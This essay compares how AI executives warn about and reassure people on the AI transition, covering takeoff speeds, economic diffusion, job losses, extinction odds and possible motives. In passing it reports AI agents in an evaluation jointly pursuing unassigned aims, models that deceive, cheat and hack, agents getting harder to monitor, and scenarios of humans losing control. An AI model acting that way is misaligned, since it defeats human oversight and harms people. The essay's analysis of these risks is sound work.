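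That is the most concrete forecast in any of these essays, and it covers March to September 2027. It is only a claim about what a swarm "could" do, so it wouldn't be refuted if nothing happened in that period. The evidence for it is a single incident during an evaluation, and Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident does support the step about motives, because the agents worked together toward an aim that nobody had given them.

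Amodei also wrote that he hadn't wanted to slow down earlier because studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, he argued, so researchers could learn something from an extra year or two. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time while AI advances very quickly, so companies should set standards together alongside legislation.

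By 30 November Amodei was asking for a law against full self-improvement, which he called "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The law would impose a compulsory wait before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. In the toy model, if every model in the chain must wait at least d months, n generations take at least n × d months, so the total time grows without limit as generations are added. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he distinguished this kind of self-improvement, which has no human participation, from the use of AI as an assistant, which he would still allow.

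Even then, Amodei rejected a halt. He wrote that stopping was infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He promised to stop if he came to believe otherwise. Olle Häggström, who writes a newsletter on AI risk, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that a driver who can't see the edge should stop, because slowing down leaves the danger in place. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) returns to the comparison in December. The comparison fits if developers can learn nothing along the way, but Amodei argues for going slowly because they learn from each model, which makes the dangers easier to see.

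Mowshowitz makes the stronger objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He can find no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Amodei would find out if it couldn't. Amodei's reassurance depends on that belief, much as Altman's depends on somebody solving alignment. Amodei does describe practices that would help, such as looking inside models and holding them back when something seems wrong, but listing sensible precautions doesn't show that they would be enough for a country of geniuses.

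### Altman's warnings since 2015

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He also thought the machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than evil, and that it could wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal. In a second part, he asked governments to regulate the technology.

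Eight years later, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted that sentence to Altman and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, said that Altman's worst fear was probably not unemployment and that he still hadn't told the senators what it was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed a statement that used the word "extinction", which he had not used in that answer.

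Altman's warnings became sharper in September 2026. On 3 September, Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, reported that some of the most powerful voices in AI were warning of more ominous AI behaviour in the weeks or months ahead. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Altman wrote on X that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly" (quoted in Scribner (2026), *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could gain too much power. He wrote that to prevent the first, alignment and safety techniques must stay ahead of what models can do.

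In July Altman treated concentrated power as the central fight and safety as an issue for later. Seven weeks later he put loss of control first. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) also quotes him as writing that the trajectory of progress "has steepened". An exponential curve always gets steeper in absolute terms, so he may have meant nothing new. But if he meant that the doubling time had shortened, that is the one condition under which his 2025 argument from past experience fails.

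He didn't propose to stop. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans* reports that he wrote that companies should accept extra time and cost for testing and monitoring, and that no amount of American competitive pressure should "justify recklessness". The next day Fortune published an interview about the strain of running OpenAI. Its headline quotes him saying "You get used to anything", which applies the argument of his 2025 essay to himself (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)).

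In November, Altman criticized the idea of gradually handing control to AI. He appeared with Brockman at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето* reports him saying, in Bulgarian translation, that people increasingly talk about such a gradual handover. Both men thought this was a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026), and Altman added that the handover could happen by accident or by design. On a podcast, he spoke of ceding control to systems "unbelievably more capable than we are", after which "we can't get it back" (TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*).

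A transition can feel gentle and still end with people no longer in charge. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable on its own, and people may never notice which one made the process irreversible. A gradual transition reduces this risk only if people use the time it gives them. Altman seems to recognize this. According to Business Today, he said it would be very bad if AI companies and the rest of the world handled the next four years as they had handled the previous four. In 2025 he had pointed to the previous five years as a reason for calm. The two remarks don't strictly conflict, since the earlier one is about how the change feels and the later one is about how people behave, but the later one is much less reassuring.

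### A limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman put their warning into a proposal on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI, calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The proposal also calls for developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

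They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely words. Better models score lower. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it measures prediction, and someone would still have to decide which score counts as too far beyond people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two men don't say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

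Altman's 2025 essay ended with the hope that humanity would scale "uneventfully through superintelligence". Someone with that hope might well ask for a speed limit, but Altman's reasoning has changed. In 2025 his plan was to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and he wrote that people were about to find out how far beyond human level AI could go. In November 2026 he and Brockman wrote that even "perfectly aligned" AI might be beyond human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. He now thinks that solving alignment is not enough and that society should decide how far to go.

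They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered control, and in the same text said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman wrote on X that day that he was excited about the next four years but had more reservations than before (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026).

### Hassabis and the odds of catastrophe

Hassabis has warned mostly about how slowly institutions move compared with AI. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and couldn't risk the same delay with AI. His July 2026 comparison with the Industrial Revolution makes the worry more specific. If change came ten times faster, governments would have about ten years to produce the equivalents of factory laws, public schooling and trade unions, which took much of the nineteenth century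 to develop. He calls this a problem of preparation, and he hasn't described a path to catastrophe in nearly as much detail as Amodei has.

Of the three leaders, Amodei has been the most willing to give a number for the risk. On a podcast in October 2023 he estimated a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. At an Axios conference in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Both phrases could cover outcomes other than extinction, such as a lasting AI-backed dictatorship.

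In January 2026 Amodei moved away from figures. He called misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability", denied that it was inevitable "or even probable" from first principles, and said that if people acted decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". These statements are compatible with a 25% chance of disaster, since three to one are good odds by most standards, though few people would accept a flight with a 25% chance of crashing. Since Amodei thinks the odds depend on people's choices, his earlier figures may have been averages over good and bad choices. He hasn't said what number he would give if companies and governments carry on as they are.

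Altman has ranked the danger and described it, but he hasn't put a probability on it in any of these statements. Insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which paraphrases him in Greek, reports that in mid-September he called the risk of human extinction quite serious. He told Fortune that a 10% chance by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, but that only limits the risk he would tolerate. Amodei's 25% covers a wider range of disasters and has no deadline, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Altman has said he agrees with Amodei about the need to slow down, but neither has said publicly whether he thinks the present risk is below the 10% that Altman called unacceptable.

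## The view that the claims are compatible

Altman and Amodei can each reassure and warn without contradicting themselves. A surgeon can honestly tell a patient that an operation will probably go well and that it could kill her. The case for compatibility rests on four distinctions that the word "transition" blurs: how smooth a change is and how fast, what AI can do and how much people use it, what most people go through and what some people lose, and the likeliest outcome and the worst one. These distinctions explain many of the apparent contradictions. They help least with Altman's claim that the transition will feel manageable, which is the hardest to reconcile with the warnings.

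### Smooth and fast at once

A measure of AI's ability that doubles every T years can again be written as N(t) = 2^(t/T). If T is 20 years, N grows by about 3.5% a year, a little faster than the world economy. If T is four months, roughly the recent doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete, N multiplies by 8 every year. Both curves are smooth, and stretching the time axis of the fast one sixty-fold gives the slow one, because 20 years is 60 times four months. Altman's picture of a curve that is vertical ahead and flat behind therefore fits an economy growing at 3.5% a year as well as it fits AI, so it doesn't show how long people have to adapt.

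Over a four-year degree, N rises by 15% on the slow curve and 4,096-fold on the fast one. An AI that can work twice as long on its own isn't necessarily twice as useful, but a student on the fast curve would still have chosen her subject with very little idea of what AI could do by the time she graduated.

A change can be both smooth and fast, so Altman's "one smooth curve" is compatible with his later remark that the trajectory "has steepened". For the same reason, Hassabis's "incremental" is compatible with his comparison to the Industrial Revolution.

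Smooth growth can also be faster than growth with a constant doubling time. Altman writes that technological progress "will keep accelerating", and a curve can accelerate while staying smooth. For example, x(t) = 1/(1 − 0.1t), with t in years, starts at 1 and reaches 2 at t = 5, 4 at t = 7.5 and 8 at t = 8.75, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Its slope is 0.1x², so its percentage growth rate is proportional to its level, rising from 10% a year at the start to 80% a year by the third doubling. AI would behave this way if an AI twice as capable improved itself at twice the percentage rate. The curve has no jump or corner before t = 10, where it goes to infinity. Someone who watched it for the first five years would see only one doubling, with five years left before that point. Real growth would hit some limit before then, but the formula doesn't show where.

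In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave "slow takeoff" a testable definition. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff includes four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, and later a year of 100% growth. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so 19% is more than six times today's growth rate.

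The curve that goes to infinity in year 10 is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Its formula is the same as 10/(10 − t), so x doubles whenever the time remaining halves. The time remaining falls from eight years to four between year 2 and year 6, which gives a complete four-year doubling. The first one-year doubling comes later, between year 8 and year 9, when the time remaining falls from two years to one. The curve goes to infinity a year after that doubling ends.

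AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, compares Christiano's definition with an older scheme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate under this scheme, as would anything that Altman, Amodei or Hassabis has described.

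Christiano's term "slow takeoff" has misled people for years. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sudden one. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps to build the next from early on, whereas a sudden one usually implies that nobody seriously used AI to develop AI until near the end. Raemon wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and feared that policymakers who heard "slow" would think they had plenty of time. Altman's word "gentle" could mislead people in the same way.

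The newsletter Astral Codex Ten had also used "slow" in this way, and later made up for it by describing a model from Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. "Able" here means clever enough in principle, before anyone has connected the AI to the necessary equipment. He expected AI that very significantly surpasses people 1 to 12 months after that. The newsletter compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point, though nobody would want to ski down it. Davidson published the model in January 2023, and each of its many inputs is an educated guess at best. It is still useful because a researcher on the "gradual" side built it, and it leaves only roughly four years between AI that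 can do a fifth of the work and AI far beyond people.

Christiano thought a slow takeoff was good news mainly because it would give people warning. They would see AI transforming the world before the situation became desperate, and they could test slightly weaker systems and bring governments in. OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2023 for preferring a gradual transition. Christiano wasn't certain that takeoff would be slow, and put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

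Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, accepts that a continuous trend can always be found but denies that it gives useful warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, he points out that an hour before scientists in Chicago achieved the first nuclear chain reaction, they had a pile that was almost critical. Astral Codex Ten's essay on the debate gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but can be measured only vaguely. At that same rate of progress, the rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

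Christiano replied that companies, unlike evolution, try to make useful things at every stage. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, so a small change could give humans a great deal of ability at once, but a company will sell a mediocre version long before it has a brilliant one. Events since then have supported him on this point. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI well before it could do most jobs, and they had notice that something was coming. Yudkowsky doubted that notice would change much. He observed that the world had "freaked out" about Covid, a fairly predictable process, without building more vaccine factories or speeding up its regulators.

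Altman's forecast of a manageable transition requires a smooth curve that is also slow enough for people to respond and has no threshold like the one between 66 and 200. His 2025 essay cites the calm of the previous five years as evidence on both points, but someone on the curve that blows up would also have had five calm years.

### What AI can do and how much people use it

Amodei has made the second part of the case himself. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, published in February 2026, he described one fast exponential in the models' ability and another, which follows from it, in their spread through the economy. He expected the result to be "extremely fast, but not instant".

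Amodei expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, if progress continues. Yet he also predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which is a modest number if AI does everything better by then. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, explains that the two forecasts fit together because Amodei expects human-level ability to take a while to spread through society.

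In the interview Amodei listed the obstacles. A large company's lawyers have to approve a new tool, somebody has to set up accounts for everyone, and the tool has to pass security and compliance checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is easy to install, and he saw no reason for developers at big firms to adopt it later than those at start-ups. But start-ups adopt such tools many months before a large company that sells food does. He said an AI model could rewrite the old software that stands in the way, but only if somebody tells it to.

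He also distinguished five very different milestones in software that people tend to merge: AI writing 90% of the lines of code, AI writing all of them, AI doing 90% of a software engineer's work from start to finish (including testing and memos), AI doing all of an engineer's present work, and demand for engineers falling by 90%. He says that even when AI does all of an engineer's present tasks, engineers may find higher-level work managing it, though he expects the 90% fall in demand eventually. His forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code was only about the first milestone, but people heard it as a forecast about jobs. Kahn adds that the forecast came true at Anthropic but not at most other businesses, where AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code in January 2026.

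Patel thought "diffusion" was a comforting excuse for what AI can't yet do. He argued that companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI can read a company's files and messages in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies. It also comes already vetted, since the company would be hiring another copy of a model it has tried. If AI were really as able as a person, companies ought to adopt it more easily than they hire people. Amodei answered that diffusion was real and would be much faster than for any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast.

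Amodei and Patel both have a point, and the evidence of slow adoption can't show which of them is right, because firms would also adopt AI slowly if it were less capable than Amodei thinks. Patel's objection mostly weakens the warnings, though. If he is right, AI is further from a "country of geniuses" than Amodei says, and people have more time. His argument also implies that slow diffusion will protect people least when AI is most capable, because a country of geniuses could handle its own compliance paperwork. So Amodei's explanation works best for the next few years and gets weaker after that.

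Amodei acts as though he believes it. Fortune (2026) reported from the same interview that Anthropic was spending more cautiously than its rivals because Amodei was confident that the technical milestone was close but less certain when revenue would follow. He said that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

Slow diffusion gives people less relief than it seems to. If the ability of frontier AI, N(t), doubles every T years and firms always use AI as it was L years ago, the ability they use is N(t − L) = 2^(−L/T) × N(t). With a doubling every four months and a delay of two years, firms use one sixty-fourth of the ability at the frontier, but the ability they use still multiplies by 8 every year. The fixed delay gives people two years' notice of what is coming but does not slow the growth. Growth in the ability firms use slows only if the delay keeps getting longer, and then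 more and more unused ability builds up in the laboratories.

A steadily growing AI industry can also produce a sudden change in the whole economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, with the AI part growing faster until it takes over. In an invented example, the AI part starts at 1 and the rest at 100. The rest grows by 3% a year and the AI part grows tenfold each year, which is how fast Amodei says Anthropic's revenue grew between 2023 and 2025. Total output goes from 101 to about 113, then 206, then 1,109. It grows by about 12% in the first year, nearly doubles in the second and more than quintuples in the third, although the AI part's growth rate never changes. By Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, because output had grown by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling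 began. Amodei says that such growth can't continue forever, and he guessed that Anthropic's would slow somewhat in 2026. The example shows only that a calm economy may not stay calm the next year, even after years of steady AI growth.

Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of this view. He argues that self-driving cars and vaccines need regulatory approval, while a catastrophe doesn't. An AI that can design a vaccine in a day changes little if the rest of the time goes to paperwork. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. Even if that prediction is wrong, slow diffusion protects people only from effects that spread through ordinary firms and offices. It doesn't slow a misaligned swarm of agents on the internet or a laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one.

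### The laboratory as the first customer

The pseudonymous newsletter writer prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, bases a reading of Altman on that exception. prinz thinks Altman's June 2025 sentence about being past the event horizon meant that OpenAI had started on the path to automating AI research, though most people took it as a remark about how quickly AI was improving in general. prinz sees the beginning of that path in Codex, a tool that writes and runs code, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, on 16 May.

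Much of the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI added self-improvement to the list of dangers it tracks in April 2025. In October it announced that it wanted an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. prinz counts back three years from the second date, notes that the target date for the "intern" falls exactly halfway through that period, and concludes that the project began in about March 2025. Anthropic seems to have seen its own coding tool in a similar way, as a possible junior researcher. It surveyed 18 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.5, with Claude Code, could replace a junior researcher, and two called it a near-complete replacement, with "meaningful caveats".

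Altman's essay gives this reading some support, since he writes that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use for faster AI research. The evidence from the dates is weaker, because companies like round deadlines and the halfway point may be a coincidence. prinz also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saying in September 2025 that an automated researcher had been the goal "for a couple years now", which puts the goal well before Codex. In July 2026 Altman said that nobody could point to one moment as the tipping point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had one in mind a year before.

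If prinz is broadly right, the gentle singularity and the fast takeoff describe different places. Inside a few companies, AI is starting to speed up AI development, while people elsewhere go about their lives and notice an app that keeps improving. Altman's two claims are then consistent, but the public calm he reports exists because people can't see the fast part. Amodei told Patel that the most surprising thing of the previous three years was how few people recognised how far the technology had come. That lack of awareness also makes the transition feel gentle, but Amodei did not find it reassuring.

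### Most people and those who lose out

The transition can be "manageable", as Altman puts it, for most people even if those in the "whole classes of jobs" he expects to go lose the careers they trained for. Averages can easily hide these losses. If 95 people in a hundred have a slightly better year and five have a ruinous one, the typical person will truthfully report that things are fine.

Job losses that affect few workers in any one year can affect many households over a decade. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of workers, chosen at random, permanently lose their occupation each year and find nothing comparable. After ten years, about 18% of workers have lost an occupation, and in about a third of two-earner couples, at least one partner has. Altman's forecast that the singularity will happen "bit by bit" is compatible with such a decade, though few of the affected couples would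 call it gentle.

The losses would also be concentrated. Amodei's forecast concerns entry-level office jobs, where people learn to do senior ones, so the losses would hit one generation especially hard, and their parents would notice too. When a whole class of jobs disappears, everyone who held one looks for work at the same time, with the same skills.

Amodei seems to expect most people to notice the losses. According to Kahn, he proposed in January that Anthropic steer its customers towards doing more with the same staff instead of the same with fewer, which "may buy us some time", and that companies find creative ways to reassign people. In a much richer world, he suggested, companies might even keep paying employees long after they stop producing economic value in the usual sense. He also wants progressive taxes, and he told the world's billionaires that if they don't support a good version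 they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". That warning suggests he doesn't expect people to feel that events are manageable.

This defence works for a transition in which job losses are serious but limited. It doesn't fit the later stage that Altman and Amodei both describe. If AI becomes better than people at essentially everything, as Amodei expects within a few years, the people who lose out will no longer be a minority in certain kinds of job. Altman's answer, that people will always want other people, is about new work and doesn't depend on averages.

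### The likely outcome and the worst one

Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, so a manageable transition could still be by far the most likely outcome. On this reading, Altman's "probably" is consistent with his signing the 2023 extinction statement, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war without calling it likely. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough for that ranking, but someone who believed in that 1% would still expect things to go well.

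A transition can avoid catastrophe and still be unmanageable. The probability of a manageable transition equals the probability of no catastrophe multiplied by the probability that life stays manageable if there is none. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the second probability has to exceed two thirds for a manageable transition to be more likely than not. If the chance is 10%, it has to exceed 56%. Someone who expects large job losses, political upheaval and new weapons even without a catastrophe may put the second probability below these thresholds. Amodei believes that humanity will prevail, but he has never claimed that the transition will probably be manageable.

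The 10% to 25% estimate is also Amodei's, while "probably manageable" is Altman's. The calculation shows that one person could hold both views, but not that either of them does.

Separating likely outcomes from merely possible ones also can't reconcile the claims when the speaker thinks the warning will probably come true. Amodei presents the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs as his forecast and a turbulent passage as inevitable. The clearest case is Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, who put the chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He called this a reluctant view, said he felt "dwarfed" by the implications, and wasn't sure society was ready for them.

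Clark forecasts AI powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor without help, but he doesn't forecast disaster. A company could have such a system and choose not to let it try. His forecast is therefore compatible with the law against full self-improvement that Amodei asked for six months later, which could stop companies from using an ability they already have. Both men think the ability is close, and Amodei wants to limit its use.

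Clark's forecast is harder to fit with Altman's. Let m be the chance of a manageable transition if AI research is fully automated by 2028, and assume, generously, that the transition is certain to be manageable if it isn't. With Clark's 60%, the overall chance is 0.6m + 0.4, which exceeds one half whenever m is more than one sixth. The two forecasts are therefore arithmetically compatible, even for someone fairly pessimistic about what follows automation. But Clark writes that a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" lies beyond full automation. Someone who accepts this has no way to estimate m, and so can't say "probably" about the whole transition with much confidence. Altman doesn't have to accept Clark's forecast, but his own company has set March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher, so he can hardly treat full automation as remote.

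### The pairs of statements

In the table, "reconciled" means that one person could believe both statements as worded. "Partly reconciled" means that both can be true only with an added assumption that the speaker hasn't defended. "In conflict" means that the statements are different answers to the same question.

| Reassuring statement | Alarming statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: the transition will be incremental | Hassabis: ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution | Reconciled | He rules out a jump in one and gives a pace in the other. |
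| Altman, 2025: progress is "one smooth curve" | Altman, September 2026: the trajectory "has steepened" | Reconciled | A curve can steepen, and even its doubling time can shrink, without a break. |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs go in one to five years, and not all jobs at once | Amodei: AI may be better than people at essentially everything within a few years | Reconciled, for the next few years | Firms take time to adopt AI, though a strong enough AI would shorten the delay. |
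| Altman, 2025: life will probably feel manageable | Altman, 2023: signature on the extinction statement | Reconciled | The statement ranks a danger and gives no probability. |
| Altman, 2025: life will probably feel manageable | Same essay: whole classes of jobs will go | Partly reconciled | This is true of most people in any one year if the losses stay limited and somebody compensates the losers. |
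| Altman, 2025: the last five years were calm | Altman, November 2026: handling the next four years like the last four would be very bad | Partly reconciled | He spoke of feelings first and of conduct later, but calm can be a cause of poor conduct. |
| Altman, June 2025: most of the path ahead "is now lit" | Altman, July 2025: "No one knows what happens next" | Partly reconciled | The lit path may be the technical one and the unknown its effects on society, but he didn't say so. |
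| Altman, 2025: life will probably feel manageable | Clark, 2026: 60% or more for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Partly reconciled | The probabilities can fit together, but Clark thinks what follows is nearly impossible to forecast. |
| Amodei: good choices can make the risks very small | Amodei, 2025: a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Partly reconciled | The 25% may average over good and bad choices, but he hasn't given the odds for each. |
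| Altman, 2025: solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available | Altman and Brockman, November 2026: even "perfectly aligned" AI may be beyond human control | In conflict | Both concern whether alignment is enough, and he appears to have changed his mind in 17 months. |
| Altman, 2025: life will probably feel manageable | Altman, 2015: AI will "most likely" end the world | In conflict | Both concern the likeliest outcome, though the earlier line may have been a joke and is ten years older. |

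## The view that the message depends on the audience

A leader could hold nearly all of these claims at once, but that doesn't explain why he stresses one of them on a given day. Altman could have opened his June 2025 essay with the risk of extinction and ended with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes, without changing any of his claims. Critics of the AI companies say that warnings make a leader's product sound powerful and steer lawmakers, while reassurance calms people who might otherwise object. Each motive would produce a different pattern of remarks, so dated statements can count for or against it.

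### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its product could end the world also implies that the product works. Critics call this tactic "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as a company hyping its products as so good that they're bad. A June 2026 blog post prompted the criticism, in which Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed. Days earlier, on 1 June, Anthropic (2026) had announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1.

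The charge makes some economic sense. A young company with little revenue has to persuade investors that its technology will matter enormously. A frightening forecast may do that better than a cheerful one, because investors expect a company to praise its own products.

But if fear sold AI, the companies that earn most from it should be spreading fear, and most of their leaders have instead played down the danger. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. By late 2024 Elon Musk was the only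 head of a very large technology company who had said plainly that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because Microsoft and Nvidia already had customers and high share prices and didn't need to frighten people to get attention.

Altman's record up to 2024 fits a narrower version of the charge, that young companies warn about AI while they need money and stop once they have some. Early in 2023 he told StrictlyVC, a podcast about venture capital, that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", according to Capital Brief. That November, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, he told an interviewer "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. By the same reasoning, he should have warned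 even less in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI was far bigger, but he warned more than he had in years.

The content of the leaders' warnings also suggests that they are not mainly advertising. When Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had disrupted cybersecurity, he was also describing a very capable product. But when he and Altman say that AI agents attack targets nobody chose, or are getting harder to monitor, they describe a defect, which would not reassure a bank thinking of buying one. Leaders who warned mainly to advertise would emphasize power and keep quiet about disobedience, but both men talked about disobedience a great deal in the autumn of 2026.

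The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when the delay to its next model made headlines. The blogger adds that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the stock that day, so index funds had to buy it whatever they thought of the essay.

### Warnings as a way to steer lawmakers

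Some critics think the companies want strict rules because small rivals can't bear the burden of complying. Others think the companies want to delay rules, and that talk of a distant catastrophe helps by drawing attention away from present harms.

Within hours of Amodei's essay of 30 November, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules aimed only at frontier laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, let the incumbents write the rules and keep out rivals, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complained that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Hindustan Times mentions a narrower suspicion that the September call for regulation, which Altman and Hassabis supported, was an attempt to hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in favour of the closed models these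 companies sell.

Le Pogam's point is mostly about effects, and it could hold even if Amodei is sincere. How well it holds depends on the rule. Compulsory testing is much more expensive for a small company, relative to its size, than for a large one. But a compulsory wait before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one would mainly slow the leader, which would have to wait each time it moved the frontier, while followers who hadn't reached the frontier wouldn't have to wait. Someone who only wanted to protect a lead would be unlikely to choose that rule.

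The evidence for postponement is better. In May 2023 Altman asked senators to consider licensing the most capable models. In May 2025 he told a different Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. Between those hearings, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly accuses Anthropic of lobbying against independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while maintaining a public image of supporting strong oversight.

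Opposing one bill proves little, because a company can support regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. But critics predicted that AI leaders would support rules in general while opposing whichever rule was closest to being adopted, and Altman's two appearances before the Senate fit that prediction closely. Amodei's position in 2026 fits it less well, because he asked for a law that would let governments block his own company's models. That is more than he would need to ask for if he were stalling, though he risked little by asking if Congress was unlikely to act.

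If either version is right, we should expect a leader to warn lawmakers more strongly than he warns anyone else, and to give vaguer warnings when a law that would bind him is close to passing.

### Reassurance as a way to calm people

The best case that Altman reassures people for effect is Pethokoukis's reading of *The Gentle Singularity* as an answer to bad polls and to Amodei's warnings about jobs. Altman's earlier remarks lend it some support. In late 2024 a Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen if the tool got smarter than people or decided to take over. Altman replied that tools were already smarter than people in many senses, and that society knew how to deal with things far more capable than any one person, provided nobody gained vastly more power than everybody else. In that interview he dismissed the danger that AI could slip out of human control, but in the autumn of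 2026 he put it first.

As the companies grew, their leaders had to answer to investors, lawyers and regulators, who do not like to hear that AI could kill people. This is a possible motive for changing the message. Amodei's emphasis changed in the same period. He published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

Amodei's case also shows why a change of emphasis can be innocent. A speaker who thinks the benefits are as real as the dangers will talk about the benefits to listeners who have heard only about the dangers. A speaker may also have changed his mind, since the chatbots of 2024 mostly did what people asked and could reasonably have made someone worry less. If the suspicious reading is right, though, customers and the public should hear calm in the same weeks that employees and officials hear alarm.

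### How to tell the explanations apart

Two other explanations don't involve the audience. A leader may have changed his mind, in which case every audience should hear the change at about the same time, after the same events. It's also possible that he is just answering the questions he is asked. If so, his tone should vary with the topic.

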